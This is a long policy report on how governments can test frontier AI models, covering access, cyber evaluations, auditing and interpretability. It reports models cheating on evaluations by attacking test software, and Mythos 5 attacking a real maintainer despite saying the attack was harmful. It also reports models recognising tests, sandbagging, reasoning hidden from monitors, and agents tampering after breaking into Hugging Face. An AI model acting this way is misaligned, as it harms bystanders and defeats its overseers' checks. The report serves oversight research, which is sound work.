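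Guarantees are weak because the stronger party can usually get out of them, a worry that helped persuade Europe to build Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski think American assurances are even less credible for AI than for satellite navigation, because private companies own the models and have obligations to their shareholders and creditors. A treaty would probably not have stopped an administration determined to act in June, but it might well have stopped the September request, which seems to have been a fairly casual decision that Washington dropped with little resistance.

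Governments with large markets could bargain instead. The EU, for example, could threaten to keep a product out, which would give American companies a reason to lobby Washington on its behalf. There is a little evidence that commercial pressure works. Rozenshtein noted at the time that the US government wanted to settle the June dispute quickly, partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. But carrying out this threat would also hurt the hospitals and businesses at home that use the product, and a country of ten million people is unlikely to have a large enough market to exert much pressure.

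Computing power gives most allies even less leverage, since the United States and China already control most of it. A country that agrees to host a large data centre could ask for access to models in return, ideally before it grants the permits. But the company could often build elsewhere, and it cannot promise to maintain access if its own government orders it to stop.

AISI can also offer companies high-quality testing. Companies want capable outsiders to find weaknesses in their safeguards, and Anthropic cited AISI's tests when it defended Fable in June. This gives AISI some influence with companies, but in September they were apparently not the main obstacle.

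If other routes fail, testers can wait until a model is on sale and buy access like any other customer. AISI could have started testing Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and a prepared team might have useful results within days. That is late, but often early enough to warn hospitals and banks. The testers would have only black-box access to the public version and would learn nothing about models that never go on general sale. Another order like June's would also cut them off along with everyone else.

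### Open-weight models as a fallback

No foreign government can switch off a model that AISI has already downloaded. The American review process that officials discussed in August would not delay new open-weight models either, because it would cover only closed ones, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). However, the best open-weight models are some months behind closed ones. AISI has put the lag at four to seven months for cyber abilities, and the research group Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, estimated only about three months in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

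These estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Raschka compared scores on general benchmarks collected by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while AISI and Epoch AI looked only at cyber abilities. Developers of open models probably work hardest on the popular general tests, which customers use to choose a model, so they may well lag further on specialised attacks. Raschka's estimate is also about seven weeks newer than Epoch AI's, and one strong release can suddenly shorten the gap. His three-month figure refers to a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and he put the best American open-weight model about six months behind. A ministry that refuses to use Chinese models in its daily work can still test one on isolated computers.

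The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July measured the gap on specific tasks. On the simulated company network that AISI had used for Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps in April, so on this exercise the open model was more than three months behind the closed frontier. That fits the longer estimates better than the shorter one. The gap was wider on a test of writing exploits for known flaws in a web browser's code. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference.

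All three estimates also compare models that people can already use. For a government that wants to know about a model before its release, the lag is longer by the number of weeks of early access it has lost.

Officials therefore cannot learn from an open-weight model what the newest closed model will do. Testers can use one to stay in practice during an interruption and to see what attackers can already do without any company watching them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. If AISI finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, officials can expect that anyone will be able to download an open-weight model with a similar ability within three to seven months, and they can use that time to prepare. They would lose much of this warning if they lost access to closed models.

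Open-weight models also carry a political risk, because the strongest ones come from China. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing could restrict future releases, for instance if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. It could not recall the copies that other governments already hold, which is a good reason to download each important model when it comes out.

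## Can another country or a private firm do the testing?

Once a government has access to a model, an ally's institute or a private firm can do most of the testing, often better than a small institute at home could. But outsiders are less able to choose the tests that matter most to a particular country, or to judge what the results mean for its hospitals and power stations. That work is harder to buy, though it takes fewer people than running the tests.

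### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI system and what harm they might do. A tester worried about petty criminals checks whether the system lets an amateur do an expert's work, while one worried about a hostile state assumes the attacker is already an expert and checks how much faster the work goes. Countries can share threat models for crimes they all suffer from, such as bank fraud. But a threat model for an attack on Norway's dams has to start from how Norway runs them, and other governments have little reason to write one.

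The tester then turns the threat model into tasks. AISI has 96 short cyber tasks, sorted by the experience a person would need, from none in cyber security to ten years or more. To measure difficulty, it timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Other institutes can copy a finished task if it uses software that is the same everywhere, such as a web browser, but they would need local authors for a task about their own tax system or about fraudulent emails in Finnish. Publishing a task also makes it less useful, because models can find the solution. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* lists searching the internet for answers as a common way models broke test rules. Testers therefore keep some of their best tasks private, so an ally has to ask for them.

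The model also needs tools, meaning software that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. Anyone can copy this software. The tester decides whether the model can use the internet and whether the developer's filters stay on, but only testers chosen by the developer may switch the filters off. In its cyber tests, AISI has allowed internet access and, as a trusted partner, switched off the filters, because it wanted to know what a capable attacker could achieve.

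Testers then have to decide how much effort to spend on finding out the most a model can do. They usually cap the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model can process on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how this cap affects a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon from roughly two hours to 14. Two competent institutes using different caps could therefore correctly report time horizons for the same model that differ by a factor of seven.

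This extra effort is affordable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, at advertised prices. Ten attempts with the more expensive model cost less than a tester earns in a week. The main expense is paying the people who build the tasks and check the results.

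Scores on cyber tests need checking, even though a model either finds the hidden flag or doesn't. Every model that AISI checked for cheating sometimes attempted it, for instance by attacking the test software to get the answer. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong in less than half of cases. AISI's staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing a result, and use another model to flag suspicious steps. Cheating badly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

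Scores can also be too low. In AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, staff examined 6,390 transcripts and found cases where tools did not work or models refused tasks. A government that buys only the scores cannot see either kind of error, so it should ask for the transcripts too.

The tester also has to report how uncertain the result is, which mostly depends on the number of tasks and attempts. A statistician in any country can calculate this. Finally, someone has to judge what officials should do about the result, which takes knowledge of the country. For example, if a model can take over a simulated network with no defenders, that person has to know whether the nation's hospital networks are much better defended than the simulated one.

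| Step | What others can do | What depends on the country |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Allies can share those for common dangers | Which services might fail, and who would attack them |
| Tasks | Anyone can copy public tasks; allies may share private ones | Local infrastructure, languages and secrets |
| Tools | Institutes can use free software | Whether the developer trusts its testers |
| Effort | Firms and allies can supply it for a fee | How persistent its likely attackers are |
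| Scoring | Firms and allies can do it, if the buyer can see transcripts | Answers that are secret or in a local language |
| Uncertainty | Any good statistician can estimate it | Very little |
| Judgement | Outsiders can advise | Most of it |

### What the Kimi K3 assessment told other countries

One country can learn a lot from another's tests. For example, the British and American assessment of Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) was published on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot AI was due to release the weights, so other governments had some warning before anyone could download the model.

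The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench, developed by Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The tester tells the model about a flaw, and the model has to turn it into a working attack in stages. It first has to make the faulty code run and crash. Later it has to read and change the browser's memory at will, and in the last stage it has to run code of the attacker's choosing, which gives the attacker full control.

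Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, scored 24 per cent, and the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage in any of the 41 tasks, so its score reflects partial progress and does not mean that it can attack a third of the flaws. The 41 failures also do not prove that it can never succeed, because a model with a 7 per cent chance of success on each task would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty.

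The second test was "The Last Ones", the simulated company network on which Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can do so, but its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

The institutes also placed the models on a common scale, using a method similar to one for marking exams, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. A lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has an even chance, a model 400 points above it succeeds about 91 per cent of the time. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run, so its score came from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores came from many tasks in several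 areas of cyber security.

The institutes gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error for this reason. But even with a wide margin, an estimate based on browser flaws is weak evidence of how well the model steals passwords or moves between computers. AISI's study of earlier open models suggests that the choice of test matters. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the closed frontier on short tasks, but nearly seven months behind on simulated networks.

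A third country could safely conclude that attackers would soon be able to download a model that can take over a small, weakly defended network once they are inside it, and that the model's own safeguards would not stop them. Those conclusions are enough to justify warning town councils and small businesses.

The same country could conclude little about its well-defended networks, because the simulated network had no defenders and contained a route deliberately built in for the attack. The test also began after the attacker had broken in, so it did not measure how well Kimi K3 breaks in. The assessment did not cover industrial control systems or biological weapons. It did not name the American models and tested them with their outer safeguards off, so a ministry could not use it to choose between products.

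Woodward and Rogoyski take the assessment as evidence that the gap between open and closed models is narrowing. AISI's separate study is better evidence, since it found the gap had shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. But AISI warned that this did not show whether open models would match the large jumps Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made.

Any country with enough computers could now download Kimi K3 and repeat the ExploitBench test, because both are public. This would catch a mistake in the institutes' work but would not fill its gaps. A different test is more informative. Irregular, a private security firm, ran one for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, using its own copy of the model and three other sets of tasks. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, but it completed none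 of the hardest tasks, which involved finding flaws in real software. Like the institutes, Irregular found that the model was better than GLM-5.2 and worse than the best closed models.

That agreement makes both sets of results more credible, though Irregular did not publish Kimi K3's success rates and AISI had worked with the firm on earlier research. Governments can also help their allies by publishing more about their methods. US AISI's (2024) report on OpenAI's o1 model had separate sections on agent design, the number and cost of attempts, uncertainty and transcript review. An outside expert could use that sort of detail to find a weak test without access to the model.

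### Tests that depend on secrets

Some tests are hard to share because they draw on classified knowledge. Suppose a tester asks a model how to make a nerve agent last longer in storage. Whoever marks the answer has to know whether the method would work, and that knowledge may exist only in a government laboratory. The developer can also learn from the question which step the government thinks is difficult.

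A government can limit leaks of secret information by dividing the testing work. Officials with clearance write the questions and mark the answers, and a cleared contractor runs the test on isolated computers. The developer learns only that the model did badly. But its engineers don't know what to correct, so the government eventually has to trust a few of them with the details or accept a cruder fix, such as blocking the whole subject.

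Testers can sometimes avoid using secret information by testing a harmless substitute task. In October 2026, AISI reported on whether coding agents could recreate published biological AI tools from limited information. This tests a relevant skill without asking for a weapon. A good result on a substitute task is weaker evidence than one on the real task, but foreign institutes and private firms can check the result.

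Most countries have never built nuclear weapons, so they could not write a classified test of an AI model's knowledge of them, however many AI experts they hired. A nuclear-armed ally could tell them the result but could hardly show them the questions. They would have to rely on the ally, and could at most ask how many questions there were, who marked the answers and which version of the model was tested. In cyber security, nearly every government has secrets that are useful for testing, because it knows the weaknesses of its own systems, but these are also the secrets it would least like to give to a foreign tester.

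A government can also keep its testing rules secret. In August 2026 the White House would not publish the AI model evaluation framework it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). If Washington tells an ally that a model passed, the ally can't judge how hard the test was.

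### Inspect, and what it leaves out

AISI released its testing software, Inspect, as open source in April 2024. The tester supplies a set of tasks, a way for the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect then runs the model on the tasks and records what happens. It can give the model tools, hold a multi-turn conversation and use a second model to score the answers.

AISI has since added a lot to it. Inspect Evals, released in November 2024, contains dozens of ready-made tests. Other free tools help testers run risky tasks in isolation, find problems in long transcripts and stop a test once the estimate is precise enough. In June 2026 AISI also published parts of the engineering set-up for its own tests. With all this, a few good programmers could probably start testing an open-weight model within weeks. Institutes that use the same software can also compare results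 more easily, which helps in joint exercises.

Inspect does not come with AISI's private tasks or its permission to switch off a developer's filters. It also cannot give testers the experience to tell a model that lacks an ability from one that has run into a broken tool. A transcript viewer helps testers search thousands of pages, but they still have to know what a real attack looks like.

Shared software also has a drawback, because every institute that uses a popular test will repeat any error in it, and their matching results will look like confirmation. European and American regulators made a similar mistake with the 737 MAX when both relied on what Boeing knew. Institutes that share Inspect should therefore write some of their own tasks.

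### The case for private auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues for leaving most of the work to private organisations, both commercial and non-profit. Developers have good reasons to keep many details secret, so publication alone cannot show outsiders whether a company is safe. Outsiders also have reason to doubt a company that checks itself. Governments could do the checking, but they may lack the expertise or speed. Financial auditors already see companies' secrets and publish conclusions that investors use, and the paper proposes similar arrangements for AI.

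These auditors would examine the whole company, including the models it sells, how it uses models internally, how well it protects them from theft and how its managers make safety decisions. A foreign institute with only online access to the model could not do this.

The paper proposes four levels of assurance to show how much an audit proves. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the paper recommends as the next goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential material and take less on trust. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so no auditor, including a government tester, can yet promise to catch a developer determined to hide something.

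Audit results also go out of date. A developer can change a model or its safeguards within days, so the paper recommends that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. A ministry that buys one audit a year would rely on an expired finding for much of that year.

Even this mostly private system needs governments. The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors", like the American body that supervises accounting firms. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Approving standards takes far fewer people than running audits, which is attractive to a small state, but those people still have to understand the subject. Several of the paper's contributors have a stake in the proposal because they work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, but they also know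 the work better than most critics do.

### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends placing independent evaluators in a developer's offices, with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. Most outside testers get only remote access to a model, shortly before its release. They learn little about how the company uses its own models in the months before that. Some serious incidents have happened during that period, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

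Evaluators have tried this twice. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. This is fairly good evidence that the approach finds faults. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or look directly at data from the relevant systems, and there was so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their investigation shows that a short visit achieves little if the company limits access.

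Since then, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised to do so continuously. Charnock and colleagues want the evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked, and the evaluators would tell readers if a removal affected the conclusions.

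This could help a dependent state a great deal by revealing dangers that its own testers cannot see from abroad. But the evaluators would take an urgent concern to a senior employee, then to the company's board and, if that failed, to an "appropriate government body". For an American company, that body would presumably be an American agency. A British minister might have to wait for the quarterly report, unless the agreement required the evaluators to tell allied institutes at the same time.

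Allied governments could try to send their own people instead. AISI has already tested the internal monitors of frontier companies, and published some early lessons in July 2026. But the US order of June 2026 applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, so a British evaluator working in San Francisco would probably have lost access that evening.

### The December 2026 deadline

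The United States is about to try outside auditing on a larger scale. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no dates until 3 December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026.

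By the same day, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. These controls should stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

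Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for completing the audit. No deadline is listed for publishing the results either. A company could meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract in December, without allied governments learning anything more about its models. Those governments should ask now to see the auditors' reports, since access will be harder to add once the contracts exist.

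### Who pays, who grants access and who may see secrets

If the company pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the company happy. *Frontier AI Auditing* recognises this and asks for other ways of paying auditors, along with standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one. A regulator could charge every developer a fee and assign the auditors itself. The Huawei centre in Oxfordshire suggests that company funding doesn't always undermine the testing, but its staff worked under an oversight board that the government had set up, and Huawei could not easily replace them, whereas an AI company that chooses its own auditor can hire a different one the next year.

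Access is a harder problem for a dependent state because money cannot solve it. A private firm in London has no more power than AISI to demand a model. Developers usually negotiate a separate contract with each outside assessor, rarely make the terms public, and can influence what the assessor examines, when it does so, and what it publishes.

Laws are beginning to help. The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to use qualified independent evaluators. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they comply with the law's rules on managing catastrophic risks. Foreign governments with no power over the companies may still benefit from the Illinois audits if the results become public.

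Secrecy also limits the use of private firms. A government can give security clearance to a domestic firm's staff, as Britain did for Huawei's testers, but it is unlikely to show a foreign evaluator the weaknesses in its power grid. The best AI evaluators are mostly American or British, so a small country may have to choose between the most skilled firm and one it can trust with secrets. It could let the foreign firm run the general tests and have its own staff run the few sensitive ones.

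### What happens while a team is being rebuilt

If a government relied on others and started building its own team only after they let it down, AI systems would keep improving while it built. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon on its short cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that trend continued and the team took two years to build, the horizon would double about 5.1 times (24 divided by 4.7), which is about a 34-fold increase. Models that could do one-hour tasks when the government started hiring would be replaced by models that could do 34-hour tasks.

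The answer depends heavily on the doubling time, as the table shows.

| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings in two years | A one-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI's estimate in November 2025 | 3 | 8 hours |
| 4.7 months | AISI's estimate in February 2026 | 5.1 | 34 hours |
| 4.2 months | METR's figures for software tasks | 5.7 | 52 hours |
| 2.9 months | The 4.7-month trend, made 60 per cent steeper | 8.2 | About 290 hours |

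The last row reflects AISI's finding, in its work on test budgets, that the past year's trend was about 60 per cent steeper when models could use 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also did much better than expected from the 4.7-month trend. AISI did not know whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, and warned against treating any of these curves as a forecast.

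A 34-fold longer horizon also doesn't make a model 34 times as dangerous, because defenders improve too and some attacks depend more on luck or stolen passwords than on persistence. A more reliable conclusion is that a government that stored today's tests as a backup would learn almost nothing from them two years later. The best models already complete nearly all of AISI's short tasks, the longest of which would take an expert 12 hours.

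Two years may also be too pessimistic for a rich country. Britain opened its institute in November 2023, and by May 2024 it had more than 30 researchers and had published its first technical results, though it built on a taskforce started earlier in 2023. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a team that needed only six months would face a horizon 2.4 times as long as when it started. This is a strong argument for keeping a small group of testers who stay in practice and could train others quickly, but a weaker one for funding a full-sized institute every year in case the allies stop helping.

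### The five questions applied to testing

The five questions for deciding what to hold at home have different answers for different parts of an evaluation. Designing tests and judging results go together because both require understanding the country's weaknesses and how tests go wrong, while running the tests is more like laboratory work.

| Question | Designing tests and judging results | Running tests |
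|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier refuse, or be ordered to? | Yes, and a willing ally still puts its own dangers first | Yes, but several suppliers exist and the software is free |
| Is rebuilding slower than the need arises? | Usually, because experience takes years | Less often, if experienced people are there to supervise |
| Can the buyer check the result? | Only with similar expertise | Yes, by repeating a sample and reading transcripts |
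| Does the work need secrets the state will not share? | Often | Only when the tasks are secret |
| Does it exercise public authority? | No, but ministers rely on it when they do | No |

Governments should therefore employ people who can design tests and judge results, and can get most of the other help they need from private firms or other countries. The main exception is tests with secret content, which cleared staff have to run at home. A country with no special secrets and a very small budget might even share test designers with a neighbour that has similar infrastructure, though it would still want one or two people of its own who could explain the results to ministers.

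The people who design the tests should still run some themselves to stay in practice. Britain has another reason to run many of its own tests, because good testing gives AISI some influence with companies. An authority that gets its access by law, as the EU does, can more easily let contractors run the tests.

When someone else runs the tests, the contract should name the exact version of the model and state which filters were off and how many tokens the model could use. It should also give the government the full transcripts and the right to show them to allies. Without the transcripts, even excellent testers at home could not tell whether the model had cheated.

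## Does a government need its own interpretability researchers?

A model can mislead even very good testers if it recognises a test and behaves well because of it. This is the main reason for a government to want interpretability as well as testing.

Short tests can also miss bad behaviour. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's behaviour for 24 hours before using it more widely as an agent inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only in later use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) found no confirmed case of four frontier models sabotaging safety research when working as coding assistants. This finding is reassuring only if the models would behave the same way in a real company.

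### AISI's replay study

AISI studied this problem after Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer during one of its cyber tests in July 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers replayed the incident. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a shorter summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns. A second AI model simulated the responses from websites and tools so that nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer.

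With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs, so the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent. Five of the six other models also attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would do harm. An official who questions a model about its intentions may therefore learn little about what it will do during a long task.

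AISI then tested eight models on 100 invented cyber exercises to see whether the incident was a fluke. Each exercise had a permitted target, but the model could also attack outsiders, such as people who maintain free software.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its written reasoning for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
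| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring because that model might have attacked if the task had been easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of space in 153 of its 200 runs, so its measured rate may be too low.

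The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to recognise the exercise as a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, though when asked afterwards it identified the purpose in 45 per cent of its answers. GPT-6 Astra instead wrote in 89 per cent of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated. Both suspicions can distort a test, because a model may behave better if it thinks it is being judged and worse if it thinks its victims are imaginary.

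Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement in Anthropic's models was real. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as AISI's. The two organisations disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the newer models' behaviour, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A minister deciding whether hospitals should use a newer model would want to know which organisation was right. Without AISI, the British government would have had only Anthropic's explanation.

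AISI did all this without examining activations. Its researchers read the models' full written reasoning, which developers often hide or shorten. That reasoning may not be accurate, since it comes from the models under investigation. The researchers suspect the cause was training that rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but this remains a hypothesis because they lacked details of how the companies had trained the models.

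### How researchers look inside a model

A model passes each token through many layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, called activations. Researchers can extract information from these lists in several ways.

The simplest interpretability tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). Researchers run the model on two sets of labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and record the activations. They then fit a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for one set and low for the other. The finished probe can score new text while the model is running. It needs access to the activations and good labels, but fitting it takes very little computing. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting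 a high score by cheating) and describes probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so an independent test of its probes would be more convincing.

A probe finds only what its makers thought to label. A dictionary of features can reveal things nobody was looking for. Researchers usually build one by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct each activation *x* from a large stock of learned patterns *d*:

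*x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …*

Training penalises the network for using many patterns at once, so most of the strengths *f* are zero for any one token. Researchers then read the passages where a pattern is strong and name it, for example, "text about being tested". The method needs far more data than a probe. Storing the activations from one layer for a billion tokens, with 8,000 numbers per token and two bytes per number, would take 16 terabytes.

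Steering changes a model's activations to see what effect this has. Researchers choose a pattern *v*, such as the difference between the average activations in tests and in ordinary use, and replace the activations *x* with *x + av*, where *a* sets the strength and direction of the change. This takes little more compute than running the model, but the developer must let outsiders alter the model's computations as well as read them.

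Steering is relevant to the dispute over the newer Claude models because a tester could suppress the pattern linked to being tested and run the test again. If the model then behaved much worse, its earlier good behaviour had probably depended on recognising the test. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and reported more misbehaviour in some cases in the model's system card (a developer's account of a model's tests and risks). The experiment needs a control, such as adding a random pattern of the same size, because any large change may make a model behave strangely.

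*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that produces sentences instead of scores. The method trains one network to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have carried much of the information. Both networks start as copies of the model under study, so training them requires the model's weights and much more computing than training a probe. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to help find cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so. However, the training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, and the researchers used other methods to check what they found.

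### What government researchers have found

UK AISI's main published work on looking inside models concerns sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. A government could mistake a sandbagging model for a harmless one. In December 2025, AISI reported on a game that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging. One team trained some of five models to underperform under certain conditions. Another team then tried to identify which ones, using the models' answers, their internals or further training.

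The second team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Examining the models' internals looked more promising than reading their answers alone, but it was not dependable. Further training worked better, and even one correct example of the task could restore a sandbagging model's hidden ability. But this training also improved some honest models, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

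That failure gave governments a good reason to distrust anyone selling a reliable sandbagging detector. It also gave testers a practical method, which is to train a model briefly on the task before measuring it. This gives them a better estimate of the model's full ability, even if they never learn whether it was sandbagging. They need the developer's permission to do this with a closed model.

AISI has also studied white-box control, which uses a model's internals to monitor it. In May 2026, AISI published a report on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee. Järviniemi and colleagues cite that report when they warn that a model may describe a harmful action as benign, so that a monitor reading its reasoning misses the harm. A monitor that reads activations might still detect it, but only if it can recognise the relevant pattern.

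### How well the methods work in late 2026

Interpretability tools can produce convincing but false explanations. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity because they had not corrected for running so many statistical comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers have a similar problem. Probes, dictionary learning and even some experiments that alter activations can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends that researchers test each explanation against specific alternatives and state how uncertain it is. A government statistician could request these tests and uncertainty estimates without being an interpretability researcher.

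Two leading company teams have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, written by Smith and seven colleagues in December 2025, reported that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving particular safety problems and measuring progress. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had aimed to understand fully how models work by breaking them into parts. The team now gives more attention to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

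Interpretability is more important to governments for the reasons Lindsey gives, even though the tools are immature. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's replay study depended on written reasoning, so AISI may learn less when it repeats the study on later models.

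Investigators still rely mostly on text. For *Unread, Not Unreadable*, the blogger Henry (2026) searched two reports on the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, one of 91 pages by METR and Redwood Research and one of 51 pages by OpenAI. Neither contained the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". Someone at OpenAI may still have examined the model's internals. The outside investigators found successful tampering, all of it small in scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. Embedded evaluators could negotiate access to internals before an incident, which would be much easier than asking for it afterwards.

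### A research group, a small team or nobody?

A full research group could develop methods that companies have no reason to develop, especially for checking companies' claims. It would also help the government hire good researchers, who often want to publish their own research. AISI's sandbagging study shows that a government group can produce results that developers and other countries can use.

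The group would depend heavily on developers for access, though. Interpretability researchers need more access than ordinary testers do, and Britain has no legal power to demand either kind. They would also compete with company teams that can examine the newest models every day. Both teams described above changed direction within about a year, so a government that had hired 30 specialists to copy their old plans might now have some of the wrong people.

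At the other extreme, a government could employ no interpretability researchers and rely on developers and academics. This costs almost nothing, and there is a reasonable case for it because the methods are unreliable, much of the best work is public, and Méloux and colleagues were able to criticise the field from universities. A country with a very small budget would probably get more protection from a second good tester than from its first interpretability researcher.

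Academics seldom have access to the internals of closed models, and a minister cannot expect them to answer a question overnight. Developers also miss problems in their own models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. It found a fourth in August because it was gathering transcripts for an outside organization, METR, to review, though it might have found the case anyway. A much wider search then found no others as serious.

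Private specialists could fill part of the gap, but they may not stay independent. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. If a government had hired Goodfire to check OpenAI's claims, it would have to find another firm after such a deal, and few do this work.

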